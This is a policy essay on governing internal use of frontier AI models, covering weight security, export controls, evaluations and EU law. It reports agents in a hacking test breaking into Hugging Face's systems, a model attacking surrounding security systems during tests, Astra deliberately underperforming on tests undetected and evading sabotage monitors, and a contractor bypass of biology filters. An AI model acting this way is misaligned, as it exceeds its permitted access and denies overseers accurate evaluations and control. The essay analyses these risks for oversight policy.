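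Slowing the transfer gives staff time to read the access logs and cut the connection, and half a model is probably of little use to anyone. Nine days is about as long as the IAEA estimates it would take to turn plutonium metal into bomb components. Once the transfer is complete, though, seizing a disk of weights may not deprive the thief of them, as recovering stolen plutonium would. Even if the logs show who took the file and when, police can't know whether there is another copy. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites concern a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024.

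Access to a model on the developer's own computers is different because the developer can withdraw it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models. For roughly two weeks, they could reach Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Nobody took the weights, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip. If an unauthorised transfer of weights also went unnoticed for two weeks, a 10-megabit limit would not be enough, because the transfer would finish in nine days.

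### How well do developers protect their weights?

RAND's five security levels classify a system by the attackers it could probably stop. SL1 is enough only against amateurs. SL2 mainly consists of good industry practice and doesn't cover attacks by insiders. The higher levels require much more:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Protection of the weights | Independent layers of security |
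|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal hacking groups and insiders | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying harder | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits the rate of outgoing data | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | The weights stay on a completely isolated network, except in production use | 8 |

*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier developers at roughly SL3. This is one writer's judgement, not an audit result, but the details support it. Anthropic allows only approved programs to run on certain systems, which is an SL4 measure. It also limits outgoing data, but it enforces that limit through its network, while SL4 requires hardware enforcement. The essay finds less public information about OpenAI, though there are signs of similar steps.

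It also lists several lapses at Anthropic. In March 2026 a misconfigured website system revealed Mythos Preview earlier than intended, and later that month staff accidentally exposed the source code of the Claude Code application. Neither mistake involved model weights, but they don't inspire confidence in the company's ability to keep out foreign intelligence services.

In 2024, RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve and thought reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Thiergart and colleagues aim to make it possible by 2028 or 2029, so that each company could switch to it within six months of deciding to. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to their draft. They mainly have in mind a company close to automating all of its AI research, when its model would be worth more for internal work than for sale. They note that OpenAI expects automated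 researchers by 2028, so such a model could exist before the security is ready.

Even an SL5 system might not stop the most capable states. RAND's experts disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 measures could stop every attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder the most capable states. The measures that would slow staff down most were also the most controversial, which is a problem for a company that depends on the model for its daily work.

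### How a capability spreads without theft

A competitor can sometimes copy a model's skills without its weights, by sending the model a large number of questions, collecting the answers and training its own model to respond in the same way. This is called distillation. The imitation usually has gaps, but making it can be much cheaper than developing the same skills independently. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, Anthropic named Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese companies it accuses of copying its models. Anthropic competes with these companies, and its accusation doesn't establish how much of their progress came from copying.

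A limit on outgoing data does little against distillation. A million answers of 1,000 words each would total about 6 gigabytes, which a 10-megabit-per-second connection could carry in 80 minutes. Limits on requests per account, which RAND includes at SL3, are more useful. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave.

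Keeping a model internal makes it harder to imitate, since outsiders can't send it questions, but it doesn't stop employees from taking ideas with them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) observes that techniques for improving AI exist in code, documents and people's heads, and that someone can sometimes pass one on in a short conversation. It identifies 44 ways such insights could leak, none of which has to involve copying a terabyte of data.

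Other developers also reach similar capabilities independently, and some publish the weights for anyone to download. In May 2026 the US government's AI evaluators judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier, according to the National Law Review. In July they found another Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier.

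These comparisons leave out unreleased models, so the gap between open-weight models and the best internal ones is probably larger. The gap also varies by task, since an open-weight model can match the frontier in coding but lag in biology.

Under a rule on internal use, security mainly delays the spread of a model's dangerous abilities. Horowitz and Kahn make the same point about export controls, which give a country a temporary lead that it has to use well. A delay of six or eight months could be enough to fix the software flaws a new model has found, but preparing defences against biological misuse may take much longer. The case for strict protection is strongest for the newest and most capable models. Once a model with the same dangerous abilities is free to download, guarding the older one protects the company's investment more than it protects the public.

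### What an inventory of vials achieves

Pathogens are a closer comparison to model weights than plutonium is, because they multiply. A laboratory worker could take a tiny sample from a vial of a listed virus, put the vial back and grow a new stock somewhere else. As with weights, an inventory check would reveal that a whole vial was missing but not that someone had taken enough to grow more.

The inventory is still useful because it records which organisms a laboratory holds and where they are. Officials can use it to check that the laboratory has registered them and that the security plan covers every freezer. Staff can notice a missing container, and investigators can start from the inventory if an outbreak looks suspicious. But it cannot show that nobody took a sample, so the US rules combine it with physical security and a government check on the people who apply for access.

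Combining an inventory with access controls is a better model for AI companies than nuclear accounting, which tries to detect theft by measuring what is left. A developer could list every model and checkpoint, store them in a few places, and focus on the people and software that can access them. An outside inspector could check servers against the list to look for unregistered copies, including on servers the developer had forgotten.

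Copying a pathogen is harder than copying a file. The thief needs a living sample, suitable equipment and the skill to grow it, and the sample may die on the way. Any new stock also has to be physically transported. A copy of a model's weights is exact, costs almost nothing and could reach another country in a couple of hours, although running it takes chips and data centres, which officials can count. If a theft is noticed the next day, a pathogen laboratory may have time to catch the thief before much new stock has been grown, but an AI company with a fast, unrestricted connection may find that a full copy of the weights is already abroad.

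### Borrowing from classification and export control

Governments already have rules for things that people can copy. Classification restricts who may read a secret, where they may read it and whom they may tell, and the law punishes people who disclose it. Counting the documents can't show whether a spy has photographed one.

Thiergart and colleagues adapt much of this system. Their weight enclaves would be in windowless rooms built to the US intelligence agencies' construction standards, with double doors to stop anyone following an authorised person inside. The enclaves' network would have no outside connection. Staff could not write and run code interactively inside an enclave, because all software there would first have to be tested and digitally signed. Experiments, including those that AI models write and run, would take place on other machines with no direct access to the weights.

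This would let a lot of productive work continue, since most engineers need a model's answers more than its weights. The draft is weaker on enforcement. A company's own chief security officer or site manager would certify the rooms, so a company under commercial pressure could approve its own shortcuts. A law could keep the technical requirements and have someone outside the company certify the rooms.

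Export control can apply to the same secrets without classifying them. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department created an export category for the weights of advanced closed models and required a licence to send them anywhere in the world. It announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, but the text was still in the federal code in July 2026, according to the National Law Review. Such a rule gives honest companies a clear duty and gives prosecutors a charge to bring against thieves, but it doesn't physically stop a transfer.

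On 12 June 2026 the department extended its controls beyond model weights by requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that this included foreign nationals who worked for Anthropic. Reuters reports that the stated reason was a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Anthropic responded by removing access for all users.

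Two weeks later the department sent a second letter, which exempted certain partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. In the letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the department said it had considered the risk of diversion and found the safeguards appropriate. The department then withdrew the controls on both models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, but the National Law Review reported later that month that Mythos was still available only to approved American institutions.

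The first letter is an important precedent for internal use. American export law can treat giving a foreign national access to a model inside the United States as an export, so a trade rule determined which of a developer's own staff could use its model. This happened within days of the models' release and without a new statute.

The order is also a poor template because it sorted people by nationality, which is weak evidence of whether a particular engineer is careful or trustworthy, and it left American employees free to use the model for anything. The department also didn't publish it. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office to the Commerce Secretary, described the action as a significant new use of export powers. An essay in the Harvard Law Review raises a more basic doubt about whether a company "exports" anything when its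 model answers a foreign user's question. The weights never leave the building in that case. If courts decided that an answer isn't an export, the department could still control transfers of the weights but would have much less power over who uses the model.

### Why staff vetting does not work for agents

The vetting used for laboratory staff transfers well to AI companies. Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels, from basic background checks to interviews with employees and their references. Monitoring would get stricter as access increased, and staff in the most sensitive roles would face restrictions after leaving. Only people at the highest level could enter the secure rooms without an escort, and two of them would have to be present at all times.

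Private companies can't investigate people as thoroughly as a government can, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether company vetting would be enough against a foreign intelligence service. Companies could compensate by giving fewer people access to the weights. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to a few dozen people at most, while others considered that unnecessary or impractical.

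An AI agent can have the same access as an employee, but most of the reasons for trusting vetting don't apply to it. Investigators can check a person's past outside the company, a person's character usually stays the same from day to day, and a person can go to prison. An agent's record consists mainly of tests and earlier work, which may stop being a good guide when engineers switch to a new checkpoint. Non-disclosure agreements and rules about nationality also have no effect on an agent.

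Another problem is that vetting assesses one person at a time, but a company can run thousands of agents from the same weights. If one of them has a dangerous flaw, the others probably have it too. Requiring two agents to approve an action is therefore a much weaker safeguard than requiring two people, unless the agents come from sufficiently different models. *Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests using AI to decide which internal models need closer examination, but warns companies to guard against collusion between models.

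Thiergart and colleagues describe a misaligned model, one that behaves in ways its developer did not intend, as a distinct kind of insider threat, but their current draft contains no measures specific to it. They argue that protections against foreign states overlap substantially with protections against such models. This is true of the limit on outgoing data, which works the same way whether a person or an agent starts the transfer. The overlap is smaller for sabotage, because an agent can put a subtle error into training code without sending anything outside.

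In some ways agents are easier to control than employees. A company can record every command an agent issues, remove its permissions instantly and shut it down without notice. It can also run agents on machines with few privileges and require a human to approve any action involving the model's weights. These measures limit what an agent can do even if nobody can tell whether it is trustworthy. However, the more often a human has to approve something, the less time the agents save.

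## How can a rule cover a hazard that nobody planned?

Before a company locks up a model and vets its users, someone has to decide that the model is dangerous enough to need these precautions. For pathogens, the US health and agriculture departments make that decision by keeping a list of named "select agents" that require registration. They must by law review the list at least every two years. A scientist can therefore check whether the rule applies before ordering a sample.

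A list can cover something that hardly anyone has made, as long as someone can describe it. In 2021 the government added hybrids that combine the virus behind Covid-19 with genes that made the 2003 SARS virus severe. Virologists could say what such a hybrid would contain and why it might be dangerous, but nobody can describe a frontier model that precisely before training. Officials could list a model by name once it existed, but staff might have been using it for weeks by then. If they listed an ability instead, such as breaking into well-protected computers, someone would have to test every new model for it.

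### Predicting what an experiment will produce

US policy on risky pathogen research is based on foreseeable results as well as named pathogens and toxins. Under the version the White House published in May 2024, scientists with federal funding had to submit an experiment for review if it involved certain pathogens or toxins and they could reasonably anticipate a dangerous result, such as a germ that spreads more easily or resists treatment. The lead scientist made the first assessment, and a committee at the institution checked it. The policy also applied if an experiment unexpectedly produced such a result, although by then the dangerous organism already existed.

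On 5 May 2025, the day before this policy was due to take effect, an executive order paused federal funding for dangerous experiments that make pathogens more harmful or more transmissible, and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The deadline passed without a new version, and the policy's future remains uncertain.

A rule for this kind of research can still rely on reviewers to anticipate hazards, because a proposal states which organism the scientists will alter, how and why. A reviewer who knows the field can compare the planned change with earlier results.

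### Why a training plan reveals so little

A frontier model first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing and code. Developers then use reinforcement learning, setting the model tasks such as repairing a program and adjusting its weights to make successful approaches more likely. Their plan specifies the data, the tasks and the computing power, but not most of the skills the model will end up with.

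Many of those skills have more than one use. To repair a flaw in a program, a model has to work out how the program handles unexpected input, which an attacker also needs to know. Reading that a training run was meant to improve coding would not help a reviewer distinguish it from other frontier training runs.

Gradual improvement can also produce a sudden result. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that completes each step 90% of the time would complete the whole attack about 3% of the time (0.9^32). If the model improved to 96% per step, it would succeed about 27% of the time. This calculation is simplified, since a real attacker can retry a failed step, but a developer could follow a steady trend in coding skill and still misjudge when a model would manage an entire attack.

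### How Mythos Preview learned to hack

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack. It attributes the model's hacking skills to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at fixing flaws.

Only a month earlier, Anthropic had described another of its models, Claude Opus 4.6, as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. When the company asked Opus 4.6 to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits, or working attacks, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 when Anthropic repeated the experiment. In another test, the models tried to crash about a thousand open-source projects, and Anthropic graded the crashes on a five-step scale of severity. Opus 4.6 reached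 the third step once, while Mythos Preview reached the top step, complete control of the program's execution, on ten fully patched targets.

Simple instructions were enough to produce these results. To search for new flaws, researchers put a program in a container with no internet connection and asked the model, in a short prompt, to find a vulnerability. Engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit overnight and found a working one in the morning. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain that they were most concerned by the model's ability to turn flaws into the components of an attack and then combine them into a complete attack.

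Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the programme giving partners access to the model, also attributes its hacking skills to its coding and reasoning. Outsiders can't check this explanation because they can't see the training data or tasks. A model that nobody "explicitly" trained to hack may still have learned from a lot of security-related code. But the explanation is plausible, since finding and fixing bugs is ordinary programming work.

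The evidence for the skills is stronger than the evidence for their origin, because the British government also tested the skills. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

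The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes sceptics who go further. They point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and that that model's launch caused no catastrophe. This is a reasonable objection to the alarm about Mythos Preview, but it should not reassure a regulator who has to predict such skills, because if the sceptics are right, at least two companies now have models with them.

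People had imagined the hacking skills, even if nobody planned them. OpenAI first published a framework for tracking dangerous abilities, including hacking, in December 2023, and the institute has tested for them since the same year. The developers couldn't say in advance which model would have the hacking skills or how strong they would be.

### Surprises in older research

Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954, also went wrong because its designers misjudged the size of the explosion. They expected the equivalent of about 6 million tons of TNT and got 15 million. They had counted on lithium-6 to feed the reaction and assumed that lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium in the fuel, would contribute almost nothing. But fast neutrons split lithium-7 as well, which produced more fuel. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing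 boat, and the US government then greatly enlarged the danger zone around the site.

Everyone knew Castle Bravo was a nuclear test, so a rule covering nuclear tests would have applied to it, but the safety margin was too small. Similarly, a rule could name hacking as a hazard and still require too little protection if the developer underestimated how well the next model could hack.

In 2001, Australian scientists reported a mousepox experiment that produced a different kind of result from the one they expected. They wanted to control mouse plagues with a virus that would make the animals infertile, and tried to strengthen the immune response by adding the mouse gene for interleukin-4, a signalling protein, to the mousepox virus. Instead, the altered virus suppressed the cells that normally kill infected tissue. It killed many mice from a naturally resistant strain, including some that had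 recently been vaccinated. Mousepox doesn't infect people, so it wouldn't have belonged on a list of human pathogens, but scientists worried that the same change could make smallpox deadlier.

The immunologists Müllbacher and Lobigs argued in a letter to the journal that published the experiment that the result could have been predicted. Scientists already knew which immune cells protected mice from mousepox, and that interleukin-4 could weaken those cells. If Müllbacher and Lobigs were right, a good reviewer could reasonably have anticipated the hazard from the proposal, even though the experimenters weren't looking for it.

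These cases weaken the claim that only AI research produces unplanned hazards. But in both, scientists could later identify the cause, lithium-7 or interleukin-4, and allow for it next time. Anthropic explains the jump from 2 exploits to 181 as the result of general improvement, which it also wants in its next model. A developer can't calculate the size of the next jump from that explanation, or remove the cause without giving up the improvement.

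### What happened while OpenAI was unsure about Astra

If developers can't predict a dangerous ability, they can measure it after training and base their controls on the result. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* works this way. The company doesn't release a model at the "High" risk level until it has sufficiently reduced the danger of severe harm. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. For hacking, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws and build working exploits of every severity in many well-protected, important systems without human help. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

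On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. The company had concluded this the night before, after a few days of tests. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing.

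OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, an update dated 18 August 2026, reported that some training and evaluation of Astra met the requirements to continue, but a significant number of tasks remained on hold. If the monitoring system flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work.

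Besides suspicion about Astra, an incident in July gave another reason for caution. Agents taking part in an OpenAI hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) links a two-week pause in some frontier training, including some of Astra's, to that incident. Smaller-scale work then resumed, but OpenAI did not restart a large training run until 28 August.

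Astra was not involved in the break-in, and OpenAI had never placed any other model at the Critical level. A rule that applied only to models at that level would therefore not have covered the agents that attacked a real company. Low or moderate test results shouldn't exempt a model from controls if it has already behaved dangerously.

On 1 September, 25 days after its first announcement, OpenAI declared Astra Critical. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known flaws into exploits. Because some of those flaws might have been in its training data, OpenAI also tested it on 20 newer ones, and during that test Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had it attack a well-protected browser and operating system. It built one attack that could run commands on a computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the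 computer.

It is less clear how much OpenAI's staff used Astra for ordinary work during those 25 days. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, describes a restricted period before the company made Astra models more widely available internally as coding agents. It also says that experience of internal deployment shaped the safeguards for release, so staff must have used Astra before the release. The card gives no dates for the restricted period or the wider use. Engineers could have been relying on Astra widely before OpenAI finished deciding whether it was Critical, or the company could have waited for that decision before widening access.

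OpenAI's decision to tighten controls before it had proof is a good precedent. A law that applied only after a developer confirmed a dangerous ability would have required nothing new during those 25 days, whereas the "cannot rule out" standard covered them. But a developer decides how much to test its model, and one that ran fewer tests might have fewer doubts. It would be safer for the law to presume that a new frontier model needs strict controls until the developer has made a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, for relaxing them.

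### Why a failed test proves little

A single working exploit shows that a model can build one, but a run of failures is much harder to interpret. A model with a 5% chance of completing an attack on each attempt would fail all of ten tests about 60% of the time (0.95^10), and the evaluators might conclude that it lacked the ability. A criminal who used the same model 100 times would have a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

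Attackers may well be able to afford that many runs. Carlini and colleagues used Mythos Preview to search OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, about a thousand times for less than $20,000 in total. One run found a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash the machine remotely. That run cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

A test result also depends on the model's tools and how much computing power it gets. In the British network simulation, models kept making progress as the institute let them generate more text, up to a limit of 100 million tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). The institute expects that Mythos Preview would have done even better with a higher limit. Its score therefore applies only to the limit tested, and a developer could raise that limit or give the model better software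 the next day without changing the weights.

Models may also recognise that someone is testing them. In experiments that pushed Astra to evade monitoring, OpenAI found that the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. This makes a low score less reassuring, though it doesn't show that Astra hid anything in its hacking tests, where it did extremely well. Evaluators look for this kind of deception in a model's written reasoning, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) notes that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information there.

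Passing a test for dangerous behaviour raises the same problem. OpenAI based one test on the Hugging Face incident. In it, a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. The company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so 56% of the time when its production safeguards were off, and Astra never did. On 9 September OpenAI added a warning to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

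Tests can exaggerate the danger too, for example when a simulated network has no defenders. They also become too easy as models improve. Mythos Preview did so well on most of Anthropic's existing hacking benchmarks that the company had to look for unknown flaws in real software instead. A law that specified one test and one score could be out of date after one or two new models.

### Counting the computing power instead

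Before training starts, developers know roughly how much computing power they will use. A company with 100,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second would reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days. State laws in California and New York use 10^26 operations as the threshold for a frontier model. California's count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and its law covers a developer that has started training and intends to use that much. Officials can apply this threshold before there are any weights to test, and they can compare a developer's figures with its chips and electricity use.

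Training compute is only a rough guide to danger. If software efficiency keeps roughly tripling each year, a developer could match a model trained today with 10^26 operations using about 3.3 × 10^25 operations in a year and 1.1 × 10^25 in two, both below the threshold. Distillation could also produce a capable model that stays below it. To address this, California's law has a state agency recommend changes to the definition every year.

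The count also leaves out most of what a developer does with a finished model. Giving an agent internet access, or ten times as long to work on a problem, takes no training. A helpful-only version may need almost the same number of operations as the version with safeguards. And the threshold doesn't distinguish a model that would be dangerous if hackers used it from one that is mainly good at translation.

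Compute is a better trigger for testing than for restrictions. Above the compute threshold, a rule could require a developer to secure the weights from the start and test each major checkpoint before staff rely on it. The results could determine how strict the controls on internal use should be. Below the threshold, a dangerous test result or an incident should be enough to bring a model under the same rules.

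### What banks do when a model changes

Testing a model at the start is not enough if engineers keep changing it, and banks have dealt with this problem for years. They use statistical models internally to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much they could lose on investments. Like frontier models in internal use, these models do productive work without being sold, and their errors can be hard to foresee.

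In their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told banks to check that such models worked as intended (validation) before first use and after material changes, and to review each model at least once a year. If validators found serious deficiencies, the bank was supposed to resolve them before using the model, or use it only under very tight constraints until then.

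The guidance called for validators who had no stake in the outcome and had enough authority to force changes. It warned that users are less likely to challenge a model when its results benefit them, and AI developers have the same problem.

In April 2026 US bank regulators replaced this text with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is more flexible. Validation still generally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validating it if the bank considers limits on use or closer monitoring. The new guidance sets no annual minimum for validation, and how often a bank validates a model depends partly on how often and how much the model changes. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for failing to follow the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices.

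It also excludes generative and agentic AI, because they are new and changing quickly. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that regulators planned to ask for public comment on how banks use such systems. Bank regulation therefore offers AI companies a useful procedure, but not an enforceable rule that already covers systems like theirs.

To borrow the procedure, a regulator would have to define a material change. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that the state laws don't specify which changes require updated disclosures between regular reports. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend a new risk report whenever a developer deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. That definition still depends on the developer noticing the difference. A regulator could add changes that are easier to verify, such as new permissions,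 further reinforcement learning or much more computation for each task.

The 2011 guidance also recommended running the old and new versions of a model side by side and comparing both with real outcomes. OpenAI has done something similar with Astra. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from internal use of OpenAI's coding agent, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation is more informative than a test with invented tasks because it resembles the work staff want the model to do.

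AI companies have less data to check their predictions against, though. A bank can forecast a daily loss that it should exceed on only 1% of trading days, or two or three days a year. If it exceeds that loss on ten days in a year, its forecasting model is probably wrong. An AI company can't wait for several catastrophes to find out whether it underestimated their probability. It can count near misses and alarms from its monitoring system, but these include only what the system catches, and Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when researchers asked it to carry out sabotage.

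## Where does internal use end if no physical material marks the boundary?

An AI company can count near misses only if it has decided where "outside" begins. A pathogen laboratory hardly has to decide this, because the same wall marks the area its registration covers, keeps out people without clearance and contains the organism.

Internal use at an AI company has three separate boundaries. The legal boundary divides research, internal use and release, which can carry different duties. The organisational boundary runs between the company's staff and its contractors, partners and outside testers. The technical boundary depends on what an agent can reach over its network connection. A model can be inside one boundary and outside another, as when a model that OpenAI had never released took part in the July break-in at Hugging Face.

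### Who counts as an insider?

The definition of internal deployment in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, taken literally, stops applying to a model as soon as an outside evaluator gets access to it. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, cites a looser definition that allows access for a few external experts. The looser definition is sensible because a rule shouldn't discourage outside testing, but it also gives a developer a reason to describe its business partners as experts.

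According to Kwon and Casper, state laws in California and New York treat a model as deployed once the developer makes it available to a third party. Giving selected partners access can therefore count as deployment, even if the model never goes on general sale. Under the EU AI Act, supplying an AI system to one outside user can be enough, whether or not the user pays.

Contractors are harder to classify as internal or external users. The data-labelling contractors who got access to Mythos Preview without its biology filters had a legitimate role in Anthropic's work, but nobody had meant to give them that access. A rule that covered only employees would miss them. It would be better to count everyone with access, whoever employs them, and to record which model version and tools each person can use. Permits for test-marketing a chemical already cap the number of people exposed, whether or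 not they work for the manufacturer.

### Does European law cover a model that nobody sells?

Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). But the Act never explicitly mentions internal deployment. Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, considers it an open question whether the Act covers internal use, and argues that it covers most of it.

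His argument depends on the difference between a model and a system. A system is one or more models together with the software, tools and permissions that let them act. The Act applies to a developer that puts a system into service, which Article 3(11) defines as supplying it for first use to someone else or "for own use in the Union". A coding agent that a developer builds for its own engineers in Paris seems to qualify, since the definition doesn't require a sale.

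For general-purpose models, however, the Act refers only to placing them on the market. A company could argue that its in-house model is exempt even if the system around it isn't. Pistillo answers with Recital 97, an introductory passage that helps interpret the law. The recital treats a model as placed on the market when its developer builds it into the developer's own system and puts that system into service. Most useful internal work needs such a system, because a bare model can't edit code or start an experiment. Pistillo adds that under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover in-house systems built on narrow models but leave out the more capable general-purpose ones.

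He also considers a broader argument that "placing on the market" includes any supply for use in the developer's own business. He doubts it, because the phrase would then mean almost the same as "putting into service".

Recital 97 also contains the best argument against Pistillo. It says that the duties for models should not apply when a developer uses its own model for purely internal processes, provided that these are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Pistillo mentions this only in a footnote, but a developer's lawyers would probably start there. They could also argue that recitals can't override the articles of a law. Pistillo uses that principle against a different recital, but his own case for covering models relies heavily on one.

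I doubt the exception would help a frontier developer much, because a model that writes product code or helps train the next product is hard to call inessential to the product. An agent that breaks into other companies' systems may well affect people's rights too. The exception seems more likely to apply to a model that only tidies internal documents.

In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, published on the legal-affairs site Lawfare, Andrš (2026) concludes more cautiously that models may fall under the Act even if they are never released to the public. Amendments in force since 27 July 2026 haven't settled the matter. According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, they mainly postponed deadlines for high-risk systems and left the core requirements unchanged.

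The position is clearer for a model that the developer later sells. The Commission counts a model's life from its large pre-training run, as Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) explains, and the duties continue through development and use, so they can cover the months when only staff had access. This doesn't establish that a developer has any duties for a model it never sells, and Pistillo warns against confusing the two questions.

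A developer could also move the legal boundary by changing who has access. "Own use" has to take place in the Union, so an American company could withhold its newest model from its European offices. Pistillo suggests the Act might still apply, because it also covers foreign systems whose output people use in the Union, such as a model that does research abroad and whose results the developer shares with its staff in Europe. It is less clear whether "output" would include a later model that the internal one helped to train. If it doesn't, a developer could automate much of its AI research outside Europe without the Act applying to that work.

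### Science or product development?

The Act has two research exemptions. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a system or model goes into service or on the market. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research and development. Recital 25 distinguishes such scientific research from product-oriented research, which is no longer exempt once the resulting system goes into service.

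The Act defines neither scientific research nor product-oriented research, so Pistillo draws on REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. REACH limits scientific research to controlled conditions and less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research can take place in a pilot plant or in full-scale production, for instance to improve a manufacturing process. He bases two tests on these definitions, the scale of the work and its purpose.

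Model organisms would pass both tests, because researchers train them to study bad behaviour under controlled conditions. So would small models that researchers build to study what happens inside a neural network. Getting more computation out of the company's chips would count as product development. On this reading, European law avoids the gap in the US chemical exemption, which, if applied to AI, could let a model used only to help build its successor remain "research".

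Other European law supports a wider exemption. A recital in the EU's data protection regulation interprets scientific research broadly, to include technological development and privately funded work. A court that followed this definition instead of the one in REACH might accept much more AI research as scientific. Scale is also an awkward test, since some scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are very large. The purpose of research can also change, as when a learning method that began as pure science becomes the basis of the next product.

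Whether the exemption applies depends mostly on the words "sole purpose". A frontier model that helps with research and also repairs the billing system has more than one purpose, however broadly a court defines science. A dedicated research system would be a harder case. Pistillo points out that the exemption refers to systems "or" models, so a company might build a science-only system around a general-purpose model and claim that it is exempt.

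### Why officials may not notice

Even a precise definition of internal use helps little if officials can't tell when a company has crossed the boundary it sets. Kwon and Casper compared the European rules, the California and New York laws, and a proposed US federal law as they stood in January 2026. They found gaps in scope, in the timing of assessments, and in what regulators know.

The federal proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, has the clearest gap in scope. It would require developers to join a government evaluation programme, but its ban on non-compliant deployment applies only when a system leaves the developer's custody. A company that never released its model could ignore the programme without breaking the ban. The state laws mention internal use but don't define how much of it is "extensive".

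Assessments usually happen at a fixed point, such as a launch, while an internal model keeps changing. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then alters every day in February, with more training, new tools and new ways of working. By March it could have very different abilities, even though the company considered each change too small to report. An internal model may also never have a launch. More teams may start using an experimental model until the company depends on it, with no identifiable date when that dependence began.

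Europe's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they comply with the Act, handles this better than a fixed timetable because it names extra tools and computing power as possible reasons for a new assessment. But the developer judges whether such changes have materially undermined its earlier case for safety, and it has an interest in deciding that they haven't.

The lack of information is the most serious of these problems because it makes the others hard to detect. Customers, independent researchers and journalists produce evidence about a released model, but only the company and its staff see an internal one. Under the federal proposal, officials could demand code, training data and weights, but they would need to know whom to ask. Kwon and Casper think a company could run a powerful internal system undetected for years, unless a whistleblower came forward or the company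 released it.

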